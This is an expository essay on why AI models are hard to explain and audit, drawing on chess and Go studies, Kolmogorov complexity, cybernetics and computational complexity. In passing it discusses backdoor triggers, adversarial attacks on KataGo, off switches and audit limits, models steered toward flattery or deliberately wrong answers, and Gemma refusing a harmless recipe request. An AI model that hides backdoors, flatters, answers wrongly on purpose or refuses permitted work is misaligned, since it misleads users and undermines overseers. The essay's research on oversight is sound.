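Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to settle the matter with a proof by contradiction. It relies on the history of expert systems, programs that engineers of the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
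2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that whatever language models can do beyond expert systems is exactly what nobody can write as rules.

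The fourth step is the weak one. Experience shows that the rules people have written were weaker than language models, but the proof requires every possible set of rules to be weaker. Yampolskiy remarks that anyone could in principle convert any AI into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements. That tree would behave exactly like the model, so at least one set of rules is as capable. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any skill. Cheng could still answer that no person would understand the tree, as Yampolskiy says. But then the obstacle is the length of the rules, and the failure of expert systems is not evidence for that.

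Even a sound version of the proof would show only that rules cannot capture everything. The rules might still cover an auditor's question, and Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable for safety.

Cheng's examples are more encouraging than the proof. One is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Each of his cuts depends on the angle of the wrist, the wear on the blade, the gap between the bones and much else. Cook Ding could not put the skill into words, but in Cheng's account an apprentice could learn it through long practice and correction. If that is right, people might learn some of a model's concepts from examples even if nobody can write them down.

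### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its activations contain many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Some of its other concepts may be foreign to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers that account for its superior play. Random guessing gets 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question. The deeper layers might still hold human concepts in a form that the detectors missed.

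In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to some of the world's best chess players. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

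Schut and colleagues found the weights using AlphaZero's search. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. They recorded the activations along the preferred continuation (z⁺) and along several worse ones (z⁻). They then looked for the weights v with the smallest total size that made v · z⁺ higher than v · z⁻ at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the total small sets most of the weights to zero, which makes the rest more likely to represent one idea.

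Researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also looked for layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

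Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already known, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The filter for teachability used as a student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than one in five of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more with examples of the concept than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

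To test whether each concept was new, the researchers tried to reconstruct it from the main directions of variation in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a closer match at every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passes is new relative to recorded human games, which is a little weaker than being new to every player.

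Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, different from those of the other players. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

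| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

(The last row contains an error, since a gain of 6 points fits 7 of 16.) The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to about 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because that pattern of rises and falls in whole puzzles requires a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice 0.32, but results from the same player are not independent. All four players improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each were as likely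 to get worse as to get better.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. No grandmaster took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so some of the gain may come from practice or from an easier second set. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but chance can still make one dozen puzzles noticeably easier than another. They also acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general. Their test with AI students included a comparison that used random positions. The same design would work for people if some grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test.

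The study therefore makes it plausible that top players can pick up a machine's concept from a handful of examples, but does not establish it. It also does not show how well they understood what they learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to attack, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. An auditor with this kind of knowledge might recognise a dangerous pattern in a model but struggle to describe it in a report for someone else to check.

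### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data on what people learn from a stronger system, though the players were not taught under controlled conditions. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became available to players over the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human play had changed little in 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016 and 2017.

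Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues found that it began to take fewer moves for a game to differ from every earlier game in the data. Before the programs appeared, the moves that first set a game apart were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the paper's index of quality. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap narrowed to about 0.10 points.

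Three results suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. The human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. Moves after the twentieth improved too, although by then 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent left the program's recommended line and a memorised sequence would no longer help.

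A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

By contrast, Bilalić and colleagues' own study of more than 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players found that players improved steadily over four decades, and that engines based on neural networks have so far had no significant effect on the best of them. One possible reason is that chess players had been learning from superhuman engines since around 2000, so they had less to learn from the newer ones. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had changed his style of play, but a change of style would not necessarily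 show up in a measure of quality.

Go players have learned from the programs but remain far weaker than them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, while no person has exceeded 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Learning from a system does not reveal where it fails, either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo. The program won nearly all its games with a strategy that would lose to an ordinary amateur, and people could then beat KataGo by copying a version of the attack. Professionals had studied with KataGo for years and adopted many of its ideas, but only a deliberate search for failures exposed this one. An auditor needs to know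 about such failures at least as much as about the model's strengths.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess and Go players can learn from positions on a board, but auditors of a language model also have to discuss what they find, and existing words may mislead them. OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that such a name encourages people to assume the machine's concept matches their own. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts, at a level of detail that makes the words reusable.

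Hewitt and colleagues defend using a word instead of a longer description in ordinary language, arguing that people would find it hard to discuss houses if they had to describe one every time. But a word helps only someone who has learned the concept, and they accept that having a name for something is not the same as understanding it.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they train only the new word's list, on examples of the behaviour that the word should produce, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one test, Gemma, a language model from Google, rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to stand for whatever it rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was "extremely not"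 the new word, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals turned out to be among the answers Gemma rated lowest. The word helped the researchers discover this, though they could also have done so by reading those answers. The effect was modest, with answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second.

In a larger test, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven behaviours, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. The instructions moved the model 83% of the way on average, so a model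 can often describe in English how a new word changes its behaviour.

But some of the descriptions would mislead a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. An auditor who took "lack" in its ordinary sense would not have predicted this.

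For concepts that people already have, new words may offer little advantage over plain instructions. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared the two on a different model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%.

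These experiments all measure how a model responds to a word, and in most of them the researchers started from a human concept. None tests whether learning the word makes a person better at predicting the model. Researchers could test this much as Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters, by asking people to predict a model's answers before and after studying examples of the word. A comparison group would study unrelated examples.

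## How short a faithful explanation can be

New concepts can shorten an explanation, but information theory limits how much. An explanation that let a reader work out everything a model does from it alone would have to contain all the information the model has about its task that the reader lacks. An auditor needs to know how long such an explanation would be and whether an audit requires one.

### Kolmogorov complexity

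The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suzuki and Wang give the example of "01" repeated a million times, a string of two million characters that the 19-character program print("01"*1000000) outputs in full. Most strings can't be shortened this much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be output by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, because a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length.

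The conditional complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that outputs it when given the question. The answer to "What is 1009 × 1013?" has low conditional complexity, because a short multiplication program can produce it. A stranger's telephone number has higher conditional complexity, because it can't be computed from the name in the question, so the program has to contain it.

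### The four-way trade-off

Suzuki and Wang use this measure to find out how short a completely faithful explanation can be. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate from it the probability of every possible output of the model, as precisely as anyone wants. The explanation can be English text, a set of rules or computer code. For a question x with the right answer y, they prove that

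−log₂ Q(y | x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer. The first term is the surprisal of that answer, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1024. L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, and C(y | x) is the complexity of the answer given the question. The second logarithm is small, about 40 bits for a million-bit explanation. The constant c depends on the interpreter and the programming language, but not on the model, the question or the answer. In words, the surprisal plus the length of the explanation cannot be less than the complexity of the answer given the question, apart from small terms.

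The proof uses the explanation to send the answer. Suppose a receiver has the question and the explanation. The interpreter calculates the probability of each possible answer. The receiver divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, in an agreed order, with each segment as long as that answer's probability. If the model answers "yes" with probability ½, "no" with ¼ and "unclear" with ¼, then "yes" covers the first half of the line, "no" the next quarter and "unclear" the last.

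The sender names an answer by giving enough binary digits to pick out a stretch of the line inside that answer's part. Every binary fraction that starts 0.0 lies in the first half, so the digit 0 means "yes". In the second half, 10 means "no" and 11 means "unclear". These codes are one, two and two digits long, which equal the surprises of the three answers. For less tidy probabilities, a code needs at most four digits more than its answer's surprise.

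The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder therefore form a program that computes the right answer from the question. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(y | x), so adding up the lengths gives the theorem. The second logarithm covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins, and the constant covers the lengths of the interpreter and the decoder.

The inequality also holds on average over the questions a model is given. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all occur together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They use shortness as a proxy for interpretability because an explanation must be short to be interpretable.

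*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) had already proved that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. That follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and it does not rule out replacing the model with a simpler one that performs equally well. Suzuki and Wang do rule this out for complex tasks, because their bound depends on the correct answers and applies to every model that gives them.

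### One answer and a million answers

For a single answer, the theorem never requires an explanation longer than the answer itself. At 10 bits a word, which is generous for English, a 300-word answer has a complexity of at most about 3,000 bits. If the model is nearly certain to give that answer, an explanation could say "it outputs the following text" and quote the text. This would be almost completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, but an auditor would not learn from it why the model produced those words. Suzuki and Wang note that the bound also applies to explanations of the model's internal values if those are counted as part of the output.

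The theorem's minimum length for an explanation is often even lower. "Why did Rome fall?" has a vast number of good answers, and a good model spreads its probability over them. The surprisal of any particular answer could be close to 3,000 bits, which leaves almost no information for the explanation to supply. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, has so little complexity that the theorem sets no useful minimum on the length of its explanation.

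Suzuki and Wang argue that surprise does not always account for nearly all of the complexity. In their example, an environment has a single right answer, which is a long string with no pattern. Once a model has learned the string, its surprise is zero, so the explanation has to contain the string. The bound matters most for memorised information like this, which nobody can derive from the question.

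A prompt can ask for a great deal of such information. For example, it might ask for the six-digit security codes of a million customers, each chosen at random by the company. A code is one of a million possibilities, so it carries about 20 bits, and the whole list carries about 20 million. If the model gives every code with near certainty, a completely faithful explanation of that output needs about 20 million bits, or some two million words at 10 bits a word. If the model has learned none of the codes and guesses, its surprise is 20 million bits and the explanation can be one sentence long. If it has learned half of them, the explanation needs about 10 million bits.

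Even without the giant prompt, an explanation of the whole model would have to be at least 20 million bits long, because someone could use it to decode the answers to a million separate questions.

The codes must also be new to the auditor, because an auditor who already has the customer database needs only the explanation "the model recites the database". In the theorem, this background knowledge would lengthen the interpreter, and the larger constant would weaken the bound. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also holds that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. It separates the complexity of describing how a model's parts fit together, which depends only on the model, from the complexity of interpreting what the parts mean.

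### Whether governance must assume incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incompletely faithful. This conclusion depends on large models working in environments of high complexity, which the theorem does not prove. They accept that nobody can calculate this complexity in practice, and offer as evidence that computers did not generate text well enough until large language models arrived. But this shows only that people had not found a short program for the task. High complexity is still very plausible for language, because a chatbot has to supply a great many facts that no rule generates.

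A perfect chess player would have a short and completely faithful explanation. The rules fit on a few pages, and a short program could in principle find a perfect move in any position by searching every continuation, although the search would take far too long to be of any use. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. An explanation that is short by this measure may therefore still be impossible for a person to use.

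The theorem also applies only to exact explanations, and a slightly inexact one can be much shorter. Suzuki and Wang prove something close to this in explaining why they did not use a simpler measure of the environment's complexity. They start with a simple probability distribution over outputs and move a tiny amount of probability onto one long, patternless output. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that output, so it can be arbitrarily long, but the short description of the old distribution is still almost right. Whether that is good enough for an auditor depends on where the error lies. If a model produces the patternless output when someone triggers a backdoor, the short description omits the behavior the auditor was looking for.

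An explanation can also be short and exactly right by claiming only one property, such as that a program's output never exceeds 100. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. However, they treat "incomplete" and "unfaithful" as the same thing, and the two would lead to different rules. The theorem gives regulators a reason to expect incomplete explanations but not to tolerate false ones, so they can still require each explanation to state what it covers and to be correct about that. If they expected unfaithful explanations, they might settle for plausible ones.

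### Proving that no shorter explanation exists

A developer might defend a long explanation by claiming that its model has no shorter one. Anyone can show that a string has a short description by running a short program that outputs it, but it is much harder to show that no such program exists. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent system of axioms has a limit, and that the system cannot prove that the complexity of any particular string (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) exceeds that limit.

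If some system had no such limit, a program could search the system's proofs until it found one showing that a string has a complexity above a billion bits, and then output that string. The program would need only the system's rules and the number one billion, which fit in a few pages of code. So a program far shorter than a billion bits would output a string that supposedly needs more than a billion, and the system would have proved something false. The argument resembles the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" seems to define that integer in 57 letters.

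Nearly all strings of a billion bits have a complexity close to a billion bits, but nobody can prove this of any particular string. Someone who watched the company draw its security codes at random has excellent reason to think that no description of the list is much shorter than the list itself, but cannot prove it. Similarly, a developer cannot prove that its model has no faithful explanation shorter than a billion bits. A failed search for a shorter explanation is not strong evidence that none exists, since short explanations can be very hard to find.

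### Requisite variety

Suzuki and Wang's theorem limits explanation. People sometimes make the broader claim that a small overseer cannot govern a large system, citing two older results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in companies, cites both results when discussing the limits of human oversight.

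In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presents his law of requisite variety as a game on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In one example the table has nine rows and three columns, and the regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. With only three columns, each outcome can cover at most three rows, so at least three different outcomes will occur across the nine rows, however well the regulator plays.

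Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus that of the regulator's responses, where variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. If Ashby's assumption holds, an overseer with few responses can therefore remove only a little of the variety a large system produces.

The assumption often fails. Ashby also gives a version for tables in which outcomes repeat within a column, where the regulator needs fewer responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a regulator does not always need at least as much variety as the disturbances, though people often cite a stronger law that requires it. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

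An off switch is an extreme case because switching a model off has the same outcome whatever the model was about to do, so a single response can deal with any number of disturbances. The overseer would rather leave the model on when it is harmless, so they must recognise when it is harmful. That takes a reliable yes-or-no judgement in each case, but not a separate response to everything the model might do. The switch must also work, and the overseer must use it in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do, and holds that Ashby's law concerns the latter.

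Ashby wrote of very large systems that "largeness in itself is not the source" of the difficulty. The difficulty usually comes from the variety of disturbances the regulator has to deal with, counting only those that threaten the outcomes of concern. A regulator with a fixed capacity does face an absolute limit, so an ecologist, for example, may have to choose between controlling virus infections and controlling bacterial ones. But the disturbances may be less varied than they look. Ashby describes a heated water bath that meets one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. A sequence of 400 disturbances can take 3⁴⁰⁰ forms, but a bath with the right response to each of the three can handle every sequence. The equivalent for an overseer would be discovering that a model's many possible failures come from a few causes.

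A regulator may not need to know what is wrong. Ashby describes a "vetoer" that receives only the signal "good" or "bad" and keeps changing the system's conditions until the signal is "good". It doesn't need to understand the system, but it does need many possible changes to try and a reliable signal of whether a state is good or bad. Auditors often lack such a signal. The vetoer must also be able to try again after a bad result, which would be impossible if the first failure did irreversible damage.

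*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law to the timing of audits. It argues that a single audit cannot be the only oversight for a fleet of AI agents, because the agents keep producing new behaviour afterwards. The paper calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", which seems right. A single audit could be enough if it established something true of all the agents' future behaviour, but a sample of their past behaviour would not be enough.

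### The good regulator theorem

The title of the second result seems to require more of an overseer. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine the outcome. They call the regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the outcome's entropy, or average surprise.

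The simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state. If a regulator's responses to the same state sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could make outcomes more predictable by always using the response whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them and become simpler without making outcomes less predictable.

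Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states, but that function can assign the same action to different states. An overseer who switches off every AI makes the outcome perfectly predictable and takes the same action in every state, so this overseer counts as a model of every AI. A regulator that always caused the same disaster would also count, because the theorem defines a good regulator by how predictable the outcome is, not by how safe it is.

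*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original title and summary misleading. It objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that even a regulator that just outputs a copy of this state counts as a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem does not extend easily beyond its restricted setting.

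*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model in a more ordinary sense. The regulator first receives information about the system and keeps the shortest summary that still allows the best decisions. Later information determines which of many possible decisions it faces. If these are varied enough, the summary must preserve everything the early information revealed about the system's probable state, because any of it might matter. An overseer who had to be ready for any question about an AI would need a summary this complete, but an auditor who only has to find out whether a model contains a backdoor can discard everything irrelevant to that question.

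## How hard it is to find a correct explanation

A model may have a short, faithful explanation that no one can find in a reasonable time. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, helps show which explanations are likely to be too hard to find.

### Searching and checking

Suppose a model has 1,000 components and an auditor wants the smallest set of them that produces some behaviour. Each component is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹, and no computer could try them all. But a large number of candidates does not make a problem hard by itself. There are also an enormous number of routes between two cities, and a navigation app finds the shortest in moments because it can discard most of them without examining them. What matters is whether a shortcut like this exists, and complexity theorists classify problems accordingly:

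- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check this quickly. If some set of 20 components gives the same output as the whole model on one input, anyone who finds the set can prove it by running those components.
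- coNP is the reverse, with a quickly checked certificate for every "no". If someone claims that an output will stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the input, one counterexample refutes the claim.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions that combine "there is" with "for every", such as whether some set of 20 components matches the model on every input. Producing the set does not settle this, because checking it means searching all the inputs for a disagreement.
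- #P contains counting problems, such as how many sets of 20 components would work.

The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but most complexity theorists believe that none does, and results about how hard it is to find explanations usually assume so. These results also concern the worst case, so a method could still be fast on most of the networks people use.

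### Explaining one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal whose software rejects a paper. The person who submitted it might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or for a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees rejection whatever else is true of the paper. For example, a sufficient reason could be that the paper is over ten pages long and in type smaller than 11 points. They might also ask how many of the possible papers with certain features the software would accept.

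Barceló and colleagues worked out how much computation it takes to answer such questions for three kinds of model. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question. A multilayer network passes its inputs through several layers of units, and each unit combines results from the layer before.

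| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Whether a proposed reason is sufficient | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with given features the model accepts | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

One can flip a perceptron's output with the fewest changes by changing the input that helps most, then the next, until the output flips. This can fail in a multilayer network, where the effect of one input depends on the others. Even checking a proposed reason may then require a search, so finding the smallest reason is harder still.

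The multilayer network is the hardest, or tied for hardest, in every row, which fits the common view that such networks are difficult to interpret. Which of the other two is easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find easy to understand, and a person could not keep a perceptron with a million weights in mind.

Combining simple models can also make them hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that explaining the joint vote of only two linear models, which are much like perceptrons, is intractable for every kind of explanation it studies. One way to see why is that two linear models can together test whether a weighted sum hits a target exactly, since one can rule out lower totals and the other higher ones. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total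 is an NP-complete problem. A small number of decision trees remains easy to explain, but an auditor who understands each part of a model may still be unable to explain what the parts do together.

### Proving that a network has a property

Safety claims usually cover every input and can be hard to prove even for small networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. If a verifier fixes which units pass numbers on and which output 0, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a standard method can check the property quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of these states, and in the worst case the verifier may have to check them all.

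Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. One such property is that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Three hundred units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, but their algorithm determines a unit's state only when it has to and could skip many units altogether.

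A violation is much easier to confirm than a proof of safety. Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, where the organisers generally don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

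Large language models are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to bring in information from other positions in the text. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose attention step copies from one position at a time, and asked whether any input makes it answer "yes". This is the same kind of question as whether a backdoor has a trigger. The problem is complete for EXPSPACE, a class that includes much harder problems than NP does, and under standard assumptions any algorithm that solves it needs at least doubly exponential time.

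This result depends on extremely long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose shortest accepted input has a length doubly exponential in the size of the model. A real model can take in only a limited amount of text, so anyone who finds a trigger can prove it by running the model once, which puts the search back in NP. The search can still be infeasible, because there are far too many prompts, even short ones, to try one by one.

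### Finding circuits

Researchers who study the insides of models often look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce one behaviour. Some now trace circuits in large language models. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard many versions of this search are in multilayer networks. Transformers contain such networks, so the results also bear on the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models.

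A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the whole model with every other neuron set to zero. Deciding whether there is one below a given size is NP-complete for a single input, and complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the circuit has to work on every input. Counting the sufficient circuits for a single input is #P-complete. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

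The problem stays hard even if the user accepts a slightly larger circuit than necessary. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to it in percentage terms as the user wants. This is also true of methods that use randomness or tolerate occasional errors.

Looking only for small circuits does not help much either. Ten neurons can be chosen from a thousand in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. A search method might still be practical if its running time rose steeply with the size of the circuit but slowly with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues show that such a method is unlikely to exist, even for shallow networks with few inputs and small weights.

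More modest questions are tractable. Finding neurons that respond strongly to examples of a concept and weakly to other examples can be done in polynomial time, because a computer can test each neuron separately. So can finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable. Suppose an auditor lists a network's 1,000 neurons. The network works with none removed and fails with all of them removed, so if they were removed in order, some removal would break it. The auditor first tries removing the first 500. If the network still works, a breaking point lies in the second half of the list, and otherwise one lies in the first half. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough to find one. The circuit left just before that removal may still contain hundreds of neurons that the behaviour does not need.

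Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a well-known method that goes through a model's components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can match the model on the examples used to find them but differ from it on others.

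### Proving that a part is unnecessary

An auditor also wants to know which parts of a model are safe to ignore. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies this question for a model's inputs, not its inner components, and proves that checking whether a single input is unnecessary can be coNP-complete. An input is necessary if even one pair of cases differs only in that input but requires different decisions, so proving it unnecessary means ruling out every such pair.

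Simas's example is a classifier that reads handwritten digits from an image divided into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, it takes 15 blocks. An auditor who relied on the test images would have discarded four blocks that can change the answer. Simas could establish this for all possible images because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf gives one prediction for a whole region of possible images, so Simas could compare regions instead of individual images.

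Adolfi and colleagues found a similar difficulty inside networks. Deciding whether a network's output stays the same no matter which few neurons are removed from a given group is coNP-complete, though the problem is tractable when the group is small.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search might not settle how a model works, because several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six components:

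- component 1 computes x₂;
- components 2 and 3 both compute x₁;
- components 4 and 5 both compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match;
- component 6 always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals x₂.

Component 1 alone gives the right output on every input. So do components 2 and 4 together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components, and they suggest incompatible explanations of the network, since only the second uses x₁. Neither explanation predicts what happens when someone alters the network. If component 1 alone produced the output, switching off component 2 would make no difference, but the output becomes wrong whenever x₁ is 1. If components 2 and 4 produced it, switching off component 1 would make no difference, but the output becomes 0 on every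 input.

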